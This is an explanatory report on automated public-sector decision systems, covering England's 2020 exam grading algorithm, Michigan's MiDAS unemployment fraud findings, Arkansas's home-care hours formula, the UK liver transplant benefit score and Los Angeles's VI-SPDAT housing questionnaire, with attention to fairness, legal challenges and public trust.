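The model also lowered poorer pupils' grades more often than richer pupils' grades. Among the most deprived third of pupils, the share with a C or above was about 10 percentage points lower than under teachers' grades. Among the least deprived third, it was about 8 points lower. Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Both findings can be true because Ofqual compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with the gaps in 2018 and 2019, not with those in teachers' grades. If teachers had graded poorer pupils more generously than exams would have, the larger cut merely removed the difference.

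Ofqual's test was a reasonable way to check whether the model made existing inequality worse. It could not detect whether poorer pupils had caught up by 2020, because a model that reproduced the old gap would have passed. Ofqual stated that standardisation was not meant to reduce inequality. It also tested whether a school's make-up affected the accuracy of the predictions. The largest reliable effect was in GCSE history, where a 10-point higher share of white pupils on free school meals went with a prediction 1.6 points too high. These checks tested distributive fairness between groups, but many of the complaints came from individuals, and the checks did not protect the method's obvious victim, a very able pupil at a school with weak results.

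Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result. But the test left out schools with fewer than ten entries in the subject, and Ofqual had to assume that teachers would rank pupils correctly, since no rankings existed for 2019. So the 2020 grades were probably less accurate than the test suggested.

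### Warnings and reversal

The House of Commons Education Committee had raised these problems a month before results day in *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020). Schools Week's *Grading system risks 'inaccuracy and bias' against disadvantaged pupils, MPs warn* reported that the committee wanted Ofqual to publish the details of its model immediately. The newspaper had also found that the model would ignore schools' recent improvement. If a school's share of A grades had risen from 10% to 20% to 30% over three years, with the same number of entries each year, the model would start from the average of 20%.

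Ofqual released a short film and a factsheet about the model in July, but it told head teachers that it would publish the precise details only on results day (Ofqual, 2020, *Letter to heads of centre*). It also forbade schools to show pupils the grades they had submitted, in order to protect teachers from pressure. Halfon, the committee's Conservative chair, wrote just before results day that only a quarter of school staff expected all pupils to get a fair deal (Halfon, 2020, *The unconscious bias of standardised grades*). He hoped that improving schools could appeal by arguing that their past results did not represent the 2020 pupils. Pupils who disagreed with a grade could sit an exam in the autumn, after most university courses had started.

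After street protests, the government and Ofqual gave way on 17 August. Each pupil would receive the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, and the same rule applied to the GCSE results three days later. Education Business' *Students from poorer families not disadvantaged by summer 2020 grades* (2021) explains that the public lacked confidence in the calculated grades. Since no pupil could get less than their teachers' grade, at least 37.7% of A level entries now had an A or better, about 50% more than in 2019.

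The reversal removed the injustice to able pupils at weak schools, but it brought back another that Ofqual had tried to prevent with its formula. Pupils with strict teachers now had worse grades than equally good pupils with generous teachers. Pupils who had taken exams in 2019 had to compete with a year group whose results were much higher.

Universities had planned for a normal year, which the calculated grades would have produced. Under those grades, 19.5% of pupils taking three A levels had AAA or better, compared with 17.9% in 2019 and 19.8% in 2017. Universities had already filled many places by 17 August. UCAS, the admissions service, estimated that about 15,000 pupils rejected by their first-choice university now had the grades it required. The government lifted its cap on student numbers, but popular courses could not expand quickly, and some universities asked pupils to wait a year.

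In September the opposition asked the Commons to make ministers give the education committee their correspondence about the grades, as Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) records. In December Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) introduced three studies of how the grades were awarded. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, concluded in 2021 that any grading model would have struggled to win public confidence in those circumstances. In July 2021 Ofqual reported that grades had been awarded fairly to pupils from poorer families, according to Education Business. By then most pupils had the grades their teachers gave them, so the finding does not show whether the model alone would have been fair.

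### Trust in exams before and after

Unlike the Dutch and Australian cases, the English one has a regular survey in which the same kinds of people answered the same question about trust shortly before and after the dispute. The polling firm YouGov conducts it for Ofqual among teachers, head teachers, pupils, parents, universities, employers and the general public.

Ofqual's *Perceptions of AS and A levels, GCSEs, and Applied General qualifications* (2021) polled people in November and December 2020, about three months after the reversal. Only 27% agreed that people trusted GCSEs in 2020, and 29% agreed about A levels. When the same respondents were asked about the qualifications in general, 75% agreed about GCSEs and 82% about A levels. These figures were almost the same as the 74% and 82% reported before the pandemic in Education Business' *Ofqual releases latest perceptions of qualifications*.

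The low figures for 2020 reflect more than the effect of the algorithm. YouGov had reminded respondents that pupils received the higher of two grades, so their answers also covered the cancelled exams, the reversal and the generous final results. The stable general figures may miss a loss of trust, because YouGov had told people not to base those answers on any one year. Somebody who had become more suspicious of exams that summer might have set that suspicion aside when answering.

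The share of young people who regarded A levels as trusted qualifications fell from 86% to 80%, a statistically significant change, even though the question was about A levels in general. Later results are in Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026), whose latest survey took place in November and December 2025.

| Agree that A levels are trusted qualifications | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
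|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 82% | 83% | 83% | 85% | 87% |
| Young people | 80% | 81% | 84% | 90% | 89% |
| Parents | 82% | 82% | 83% | 79% | 80% |
| Teachers | 89% | 90% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Head teachers | 88% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| General public | 76% | 74% | 75% | 80% | 81% |

By 2023 young people's trust was above its level before the cancelled exams. The pupils of 2020 may not have changed their minds, though, because YouGov interviews a new sample each time. An 18-year-old who answered in 2025 was 13 when the government withdrew the grades. The survey can show that the dispute did not put later pupils off A levels, but not whether the pupils of 2020 regained their trust.

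Trust fell more clearly in 2021, a year after the algorithm, when the government cancelled exams again and teachers set the grades without a statistical model. The general public's trust in GCSEs fell from 73% to 66% and reached 75% only in 2025. The share of all respondents who believed that A level standards stay the same from year to year fell from 50% in 2020 to 45% in 2021 and 44% in 2022. The decline was steepest among universities, from 55% to 41% and then 40%. Among employers, the share fell from 42% to 34%. Both groups use grades to choose between people, so they have the most reason to care if an A becomes easier to get.

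This pattern supports Ofqual's warning that inflated grades would damage confidence, and it is evidence against blaming the algorithm alone, but it does not prove either point. Ofqual changed the wording of the A level questions slightly in 2021, and the instruction to ignore individual years may have hidden a fall that had already happened in 2020. The drop did not last. In 2025, 55% of respondents believed that A level standards were stable, more than in 2020, and the figures for universities (51%) and employers (50%) had largely or fully recovered. People still disagree about standards, as 51% of young people thought it was getting harder each year to earn the same A level grade, while 46% of employers thought it was getting easier.

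These questions are about the qualifications, so they don't show whether Ofqual or the education department lost trust for good. A person can trust A levels, which have existed since 1951, and still think that either body behaved badly. The survey's questions on appeals come closer to measuring how people judged the treatment of pupils. Among those who knew about the appeals process in 2020, 30% thought it was fair for A levels, compared with 47% for the process in a normal year. In 2025 about half of respondents considered the normal process fair.

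## Michigan and Arkansas: unemployment fraud findings and home-care hours

Systems in Michigan and Arkansas drew less attention than England's exam formula but lasted much longer. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, fine them and take the money from their tax refunds and wages. In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people receive, and many lost hours although their health had not improved. Both systems applied fixed rules that officials had chosen.

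### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect unemployment fraud. A federal judge described its steps in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, issued in December 2020 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, and called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used paper. If no answer arrived in time, the program recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency.

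Some multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding even if the claimant also indicated that any mistake was unintentional. One was "I needed the money", according to a July 2020 investigation by the news site Bridge Michigan. An honest person could easily have chosen that answer to explain why they had applied for benefits, and MiDAS could not determine what claimants had intended.

The program then sent notices, often at night, that explained why the agency thought it had overpaid but not why it thought the claimant had lied. The agency demanded the benefit back, plus interest and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, with the higher rate for sums of $500 or more. A claimant had 30 days to appeal. After that MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and if the claimant did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

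Many people missed the deadline because they had stopped claiming benefits long before. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency sent her an online questionnaire in May 2014 and recorded her as having committed fraud in May 2015. It demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted to deleting the agency's emails and leaving its online letters unread, so she was partly responsible for not responding. But MiDAS treated her silence as proof of fraud, when silence from someone who has not claimed for a year is very weak evidence of it.

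The agency also averaged wages, as Australia's Robodebt scheme later did, but over a quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and receives $300 a week in benefit for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $500 a week throughout. If $500 a week is too much to qualify for any benefit, the agency reclaims the $2,400, adds Michigan's maximum penalty of 400%, or $9,600, and demands $12,000 before interest. Robodebt's recovery fee was 10%.

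### What Michigan hoped to gain

When Michigan asked for bids in 2010, its stated aim was to "reduce the costs of operations". According to Bridge Michigan, the state owed the federal government almost $4 billion for unemployment benefits paid during the recession. Auditors had concluded that staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, and that this might have cost $158 million to $278 million in overpayments over three years. The state also cut more than 500 agency jobs in the year MiDAS started. In the system's first quarter, the agency recovered $63 million in overpayments, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

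A consultancy, CSG, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff considered fraud findings too harsh. It recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also recommended that an examiner review the computer's proposed decisions, and that the questionnaire state clearly that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake. The agency adopted the averaging, but its new questionnaire left out the clearer wording and no longer warned people that not replying would lead to a fraud finding. FAST Enterprises wrote the software, but an agency manager testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. The worst features of MiDAS were therefore the result of policy choices more than programming mistakes.

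### How many findings were wrong

In the state's first partial review, officials rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and found that 20,965 of those rechecked, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% is the best-known figure in the case, and Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, applies it in *Automated Stategraft* to all the findings of those two years.

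But the rate was lower in the cases that officials checked later. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of that review, which ended in August 2017. The number of reversals below is calculated from its percentages.

| Fraud findings without an appeal | Cases | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
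| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,100 | 70% |

Appeals had already settled another 4,955 cases. All these findings together concerned 49,910 people, since some people had more than one case.

Fraud findings were unreliable even when a human investigator was involved. Officials later withdrew 44% of these findings, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. Staff who decided cases used the same rules as the computer, including one that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, so the gap between the withdrawal rates does not measure how much the investigators helped.

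A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, not that the person had been entitled to the money. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. They would not count as false positives in a system that looked only for incorrect claims, but this system could not distinguish mistakes from fraud and wrongly fined them as if they had lied.

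The agency's own interim figures raise doubts about this account. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that in May 2017, 72% of the reversals in the batch under review involved wages averaged over a quarter. The federal Department of Labor had by then rejected averaging as proof that someone had worked while claiming benefits. In the averaged cases, the agency had no sound evidence of an overpayment, let alone of fraud. The published totals don't show how many of the 44,100 owed nothing.

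### Refunds and damages

The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, four months after several claimants and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal group, sued it in federal court. It settled that case early in 2017 by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings, and it later refunded more than $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer identified a mismatch. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%, which Kohl says is still among the highest in the country.

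People found it harder to get compensation for the harm itself. Cahoo and others sued the contractors and agency officials in federal court. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) summarises the ruling). The court decided only that the supervisors were not personally liable, without finding that the procedures were fair.

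Grant Bauserman sued the state of Michigan after its Unemployment Insurance Agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He had protested in time, but the state still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to every payment, and it returned the money. The state argued that Bauserman and the others in the case could not also claim damages, and the dispute went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights and no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and thought that it did not justify damages in this case.

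The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. About 3,200 people share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. They are about 8% of the 40,000 people the agency acknowledges wrongly accusing. The settlement covers only people whose money the state took without giving them a chance to defend themselves. Michigan Public (2022) reported that it also excludes anyone whose money the state first took before a cut-off date. The cut-off probably exists because claimants had to act within six months of losing their money, a limit that had already removed one of the three original plaintiffs.

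Some people were still paying long after the scandal. Felicia Christian received $2,500 in benefits in 2014, and the agency demanded nearly $100,000. Judges cleared her of wrongdoing in 2018 and 2019, but when she claimed benefits again in 2020, the agency deducted nearly $300 every two weeks for what it said was the remaining debt. Kohl reports that the agency still treats a fraud finding as final if the person did not appeal within 30 days, even if the notice went to an old address, and still collects from some of these people.

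The debts may also have bankrupted people. A state representative, in a statement by the Michigan House Democrats, cites the agency's own count of 1,100 people who filed for bankruptcy after being falsely accused. Some of them might have gone bankrupt anyway after losing their jobs, but a demand for five times the benefit they had received must have made that more likely.

### Home care by formula in Arkansas

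Arkansas used a formula to allocate hours of home care. Through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, the state pays attendants to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The programme, ARChoices, served about 8,800 people in 2018. Until the end of 2015, nurses set each person's hours using their professional judgement. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes the system that replaced this, in which an assessor fills in a computerised questionnaire called ArPath and a method called Resource Utilization Groups turns the answers into a number of hours.

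Templeton Watch's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), a copy of an article from the news site The Verge, describes how the change affected Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. In 2016 an assessor asked Dobbs the usual questions, such as how much help she needed with eating and using the bathroom, and typed the answers into a computer, which cut her care to 32 hours a week. Dobbs pleaded with the assessor, but neither seemed to understand the reason for the cut.

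The formula used about 60 items from the assessment to place a person in a care group, and everyone in a group got the same hours, so small differences in the answers could have large effects. Suppose people who need full help with three daily tasks get 40 hours a week, and people who need it with two get 28. If last year's assessor recorded that a man could not eat alone, and this year's records that he can eat with some help, he loses 12 hours a week even though his condition has not changed. A nurse with discretion could have taken off an hour or two, or nothing.

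The lawsuits also revealed that the vendor had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes problems and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. These errors gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. Some inputs also made little sense when assessors took them literally, as when one recorded no foot problems for a person because they were an amputee. Neither Dobbs nor anyone else on the programme could have found the coding errors from a letter that gave only the new number of hours.

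### Consistency as a reason

Arkansas defended the formula as objective. The department said federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool to allocate hours. During the litigation, a federal Medicaid official confirmed this in an email quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*. The official wrote that the state could not go back to relying on nurses' discretion because the federal government would not approve a "subjective methodology".

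If one nurse would give a person 30 hours of care and another would give the same person 45, the person's care depends on which nurse visits, which is unfair. A formula removes that difference when assessors give the same answers on its questionnaire. But assessors still choose the answers, so some of the inconsistency moves from the hours to the questionnaire, where it is harder to notice. A coding error in the formula is also repeated for everyone it affects, while a nurse's misjudgement harms one patient.

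### Winning on notice

Legal Aid of Arkansas, a non-profit law office, challenged the cuts in two courts. In federal court it represented Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, and won in November 2016. The judge ruled that the state had not adequately told people how it now worked out their hours. The decision protected more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). Jacobs lost her other argument, that the state had to follow standards people could find out, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Jacobs v. Gillespie*. The state could still cut hours if it explained the cuts better.

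Seven people sued in Arkansas state court in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their care by an average of 43%. A judge temporarily barred the department from reducing their hours, and the state's supreme court upheld the order that November, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. On 14 May 2018 the judge ruled that the state had adopted the method unlawfully, because its public notice had not made clear what was changing or how much it mattered. The department could not use the formula for anyone until it had followed the proper procedure.

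The department responded within days with an emergency rule, which needs no public notice. The judge still told it to stop using the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018).

Both courts ruled on procedural grounds, and neither held that a formula could not be used to set care hours or that these hours were too low. A state that loses such a case can publish a proper notice and bring the formula back, or adopt another, as Arkansas did. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by the advocates who had fought the first system, describes its replacement as technically simpler but still algorithmic. The new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, and for many the cuts took effect before they could appeal. The advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. This is one side's account, but it shows that a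 ruling on notice may do little to protect the people who won it.

A federal court in Idaho went somewhat further on openness. Idaho was considering an assessment tool whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, says the judge ruled that the state could not withhold the manual from people at any stage of the process, especially during an appeal. Such access would have helped in Arkansas, where lawyers found the coding errors only because they had sued.

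### Trust and later claiming

Nobody appears to have measured how either system affected people's trust. Neither state has an equivalent of the yearly ratings that Dutch recipients give their benefits agency, and no survey compares accused claimants in Michigan with others, or ARChoices clients before and after 2016.

Michigan's officials have assumed that they lost the public's trust. In 2017 the state spoke of restoring it, and in 2022 the agency's director still wrote in *Michigan's jobless agency is ready for reform* (Dale, 2022) that rebuilding it would take time and effort. These statements suggest that the agency had a bad reputation, but they don't measure it. In 2020 Tony Paris, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, told Bridge Michigan that clients did not know an algorithm was involved and "just think government is bad". This is second-hand evidence about people in a legal dispute,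 but it suggests that they blamed the state as a whole rather than one agency or its software.

The share of Michigan's jobless people who received benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. This figure doesn't separate people who never applied from those the agency turned down, so the fall is consistent with people having become afraid to claim but doesn't prove it. In 2011 the state had also shortened how long people could receive benefits and disqualified more of them, and MiDAS itself blocked many claims. Steve Gray, who had exposed the false accusations as an advocate and then ran the agency, thought the low rate was built into the system.

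The pandemic showed that people will claim benefits from an agency with a bad reputation when they need the money. Michigan received 1.7 million claims in the spring of 2020. The computer flagged about a third of all claims for possible fraud, and many payments stopped for weeks or months. One woman tried more than 30 times to upload proof of her identity. The agency was again suspecting many honest people, but it had a better reason than in 2013, because it was dealing with real criminals and the state police warned that more than 100,000 claims might be false.

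A court ordered Arkansas to release its numbers of care assessments, which might have helped show whether people still sought care under the state's formula. The state posted files for 2005–2015 and 2017–2019 but left out 2016, the formula's first year. Even a complete series would not show why people stayed away, because the state merged two programmes when it introduced the formula.

### What states automate in 2026

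Michigan replaced its old unemployment system with one called MiUI on 9 November 2026, more than a year later than planned. MiUI handles new claims, weekly certification (confirming that one is still out of work) and job-search records, so that staff can spend more time on complicated cases. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, adds that the agency hopes to rebuild public trust gradually through consistent performance. Michigan is also suing the federal government for ending funding for improvements to the state's unemployment system, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's October announcement, *AG Nessel Sues Trump Administration for Terminating Funding for Unemployment Insurance System* (2026).

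MiUI still includes fraud detection, and the agency still sends fact-finding questionnaires. Some people will get one during the changeover because the system has marked their certification as late. The agency says it will review each of these cases individually and excuse most of them, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). That is a clear improvement on a default finding of fraud. But people can no longer certify through the automated phone line or file a new claim by phone, so more now depend on reading messages in an online account. Many of MiDAS's victims came to owe money because messages went unread.

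Other states automate much of the same work. Kohl writes that most of them have contracts with companies whose software flags suspicious unemployment claims, and that MiDAS became a basis for products that other states could buy. The consultancy Deloitte supported the unemployment systems of 15 states in 2023, including California and Florida, and Michigan hired it that year to build its new system. Federal guidance from November 2023 forbids states to let such systems decide claims without human review. Michigan's figures suggest that human review may not be enough. Investigators had looked at more than 22,000 of the MiDAS cases, and the state still had to withdraw 44% of the findings.

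## Ranking people for scarce help: donated livers in the UK and housing in Los Angeles

When a service hands out something scarce, even a perfect calculation leaves some eligible people without help. Michigan's agency, by contrast, could have treated every claimant correctly by checking the evidence before accusing anyone. In the UK, a score decides which patient gets the first offer of a donated liver, and in Los Angeles, a questionnaire has ranked homeless people for subsidised housing. Both systems have led to disputes over who should go without.

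### How the UK liver score works

At the end of March 2025, 584 adults were on the UK's active liver waiting list, according to the British Liver Trust's *Potential for hundreds more liver transplants*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, used to offer livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient by need. Since March 2018, a national scheme has offered livers from donors who died of a brain injury to named adults anywhere in the country. Children and people whose liver has suddenly failed have priority over these adults. Livers from donors whose heart stopped still go to the nearest centre, where doctors choose the patient.

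The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the planners considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest first and keeps deaths on the waiting list low, but the sickest may not live as long after surgery. Ranking by utility favours whoever would live longest with the new liver. Ranking by benefit favours whoever would gain the most extra life from it. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most years of life in simulations that compared these goals with the old regional method, and the UK chose it. Most countries rank mainly by urgency.

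NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's estimated survival over five years with a particular liver, minus their estimated survival over the same five years on the waiting list. The score is in days, so the five-year limit caps it at 1,826. The calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, but their doctors can decline it. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, 69 patients were offered 11 or more livers, and one was offered 34 (NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*).

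### What the five-year limit leaves out

Suppose a liver suits both a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old. Without a transplant, the younger patient would live another 900 days on average and the older one 300, and neither would survive five years. The table shows how the result depends on the period counted.

| Period counted | 25-year-old: days lived with a transplant | 25-year-old: gain | 60-year-old: days lived with a transplant | 60-year-old: gain |
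|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1,600 | 700 | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| 10 years | 3,100 | 2,200 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| 15 years | 4,500 | 3,600 | 3,700 | 3,400 |

Both patients do equally well in the first five years after surgery, so the 25-year-old's extra decades of life don't count and the 60-year-old gets the liver. Counting ten years would narrow the gap but still rank the 60-year-old first. The 25-year-old would rank first only if 15 years were counted.

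There is still a good argument for the five-year order. The 25-year-old can probably wait for another liver, and if one arrives in time, both patients live. The argument fails if a long wait does lasting harm, or if older patients with higher scores keep joining the list.

A modelling study published in 2024 tested the score on the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. The researchers filled gaps in the records with synthetic data. The results cover the 1,808 people with complete records who were ill enough for the waiting list.

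| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity, and their predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same. Nearly all of the gap in the benefit score comes from the prediction that older patients would die much sooner without a transplant. The five-year limit therefore removes the younger group's main advantage, but it does not by itself put older patients ahead.

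Older people may die sooner than younger people who are equally ill. But the service originally estimated survival on the waiting list from 4,827 patients who registered between 2006 and 2012, when centres chose patients by need. If doctors rushed very sick young people into surgery, few of them would have died waiting, and the model could overestimate how long such patients survive without a transplant. The researchers also warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

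The researchers found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely liver offer while their UKELD score was still below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60 for a likely offer. The American system and Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, did not favour either age group. The study compared scores, not actual waits, so it does not show how many extra months young patients spent waiting.

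### Cancer patients and corrections to the score

The score subtracts expected survival without a transplant, so it ranks people low if the model predicts they will live long on the waiting list. In 2023, researchers in The Lancet criticised the result for patients with liver cancer as implausible. The model could predict that someone with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than a similar patient without cancer, which would put the cancer patient lower on the list.

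PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient groups, reports that the transplant service adjusted the score to deal with an unintended consequence for these patients. In April 2025 the groups were still asking whether the change had worked. Only four of the 59 patients who had received at least 11 offers on the two score-ranked pathways had liver cancer, although cancer patients made up about a fifth of registrations on those pathways. Cancer patients may seldom have stayed at the top of the list, or their doctors may have accepted earlier offers.

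The service has had other trouble with the formula. In September 2019 an untested change went live by accident during an update to the kidney scheme, and altered how many patients appeared as named candidates for a liver. The service removed it after eight days. Statisticians later tried to update the score's estimates with newer data and got "unexpected results", according to *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant paper for its liver advisers. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the service stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, which had been a factor in the new estimates.

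### The transplant service's defence

The service judges the scheme mainly by deaths. Its own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years while survival after surgery did not get worse. The scheme also evened out death rates between age groups. This is a strong reply to the complaint about age, because returning to the old method might save some younger patients but lead to more deaths among older ones.

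The results over a longer period are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, and since then the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the share was 12% to 14% before the scheme and has been 9% to 14% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants during part of this period, so the variation is hard to attribute to the score. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

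Younger patients also care about the years of life lost and the years spent ill on the waiting list, but a count of deaths leaves out both. A death at 30 counts the same as a death at 65. Many patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease, are diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. One patient quoted in the joint response waited more than three years, had to stop working and described the time as existing, not living. Another, who received a liver at 27, had secretly considered suicide.

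The scheme treats people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, differently. They need a transplant although their risk of death is lower. The service ranks them by waiting time and randomly sets aside about a tenth of livers for them, which gave them 491 of 4,910 livers in the period it reviewed.

### The review and its aftermath

The service began a formal review, and a draft of its recommendations circulated in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft, the benefit score would be replaced with one based on need. The new score would include factors beyond UKELD, possibly quality of life, and would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal against their priority, and a tool would let people calculate their scores. The charity welcomed most of this but objected that changes agreed more than five years earlier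 had still not happened.

These proposals address the fairness of the process as well as the outcomes. Patients today cannot easily find out why someone else was ranked ahead of them, and PSC Support argues that an appeal is useless unless people can see and understand their score.

Change has been slow. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 altered only details, such as how many livers a centre may accept at once (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025)). In November 2025 the service's statisticians were still working out what the review's recommendations would do (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*). NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe as one of two people leading the implementation. He appears to be the I. A. Rowe who co-wrote the 2024 modelling study.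 If so, one of the score's critics is helping to lead its replacement.

The service can act quickly when a rule is simpler, as it did with hearts. Adults used to come before children for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and doctors and families complained that children waited five times as long. On 2 December 2026 the service announced that children would get much higher priority from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Replacing the liver score takes more than the single decision needed to move children up a queue, because the service would have to choose a new goal, estimate a new model and change the computer systems.

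### The Los Angeles questionnaire

Los Angeles County has far fewer subsidised homes with support services than people who qualify for them. Its homelessness authority ranked applicants with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that the consultancy OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions launched in 2013 and that many American cities adopted. An outreach worker asked about health, drug use, visits to emergency rooms, contact with the police, violence, and risky acts such as selling sex. A single adult could score up to 17 points, and a score of 8 or more pointed to permanent housing with support.

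The liver score relies largely on blood tests, whereas the VI-SPDAT relied on what people were willing to tell a stranger. Suppose two men have identical histories that should earn nine points. One admits everything, but the other leaves out his drug use and two arrests because he fears that the police might see his answers, so he scores six and misses the cut-off. People who distrust the authorities the most can therefore end up with the lowest priority, which means that distrust helps to cause the unequal result and also grows out of it.

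Studies elsewhere in the United States had found that white people were more likely than people of colour to score high enough for supportive housing. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup analysed scores from Los Angeles and found that Black and Latino people there also received top-priority scores less often than white people. The gap was especially wide among young adults. Black people make up less than a tenth of the county's residents but about a third of its homeless population.

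A gap in scores does not prove that the questionnaire was biased. If discrimination by landlords and employers pushes relatively healthy Black people into homelessness, the average Black applicant could be less ill than the average white one. But the same gap would appear if Black applicants disclosed fewer of their problems, or if the questions were better suited to how white people tend to report theirs. For example, a question that counts emergency-room visits gives points for using care, so it misses sick people who avoid hospitals.

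Researchers can tell these explanations apart by checking what happened to people later. Researchers at UCLA and USC worked with the authority on a replacement tool. They linked people's answers to county records of later harm, such as hospital stays, jail and death, and used the results to reword questions and change the points for each answer. They also examined whether the tool was equally accurate for different racial groups. Checking later outcomes is a better test than comparing average scores, but county records include only harm that reached a county service, so a person who avoids hospitals looks safer in both the records and their answers.

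OrgCode itself announced in 2020 that it would phase out the VI-SPDAT. But even a perfect questionnaire would not have increased the number of homes, and a city that drops the VI-SPDAT still has to decide whom to house first.

### Ranking when there is less to share

Two 2026 papers argue that gaps between groups depend on how scarce the help is, even when the ranking is unbiased. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares a strict ranking, which serves the top category completely before the next gets anything, with weighted shares, which give every category a fixed part of the supply.

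They illustrate this with October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city, where refugees were more likely than others to be in families. They assumed that the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters and that families came first. Under strict ranking, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of non-refugees would get a home, which makes a refugee's chance about a quarter higher. Giving families 70% of the homes and single adults 30% would cut that advantage to 13%.

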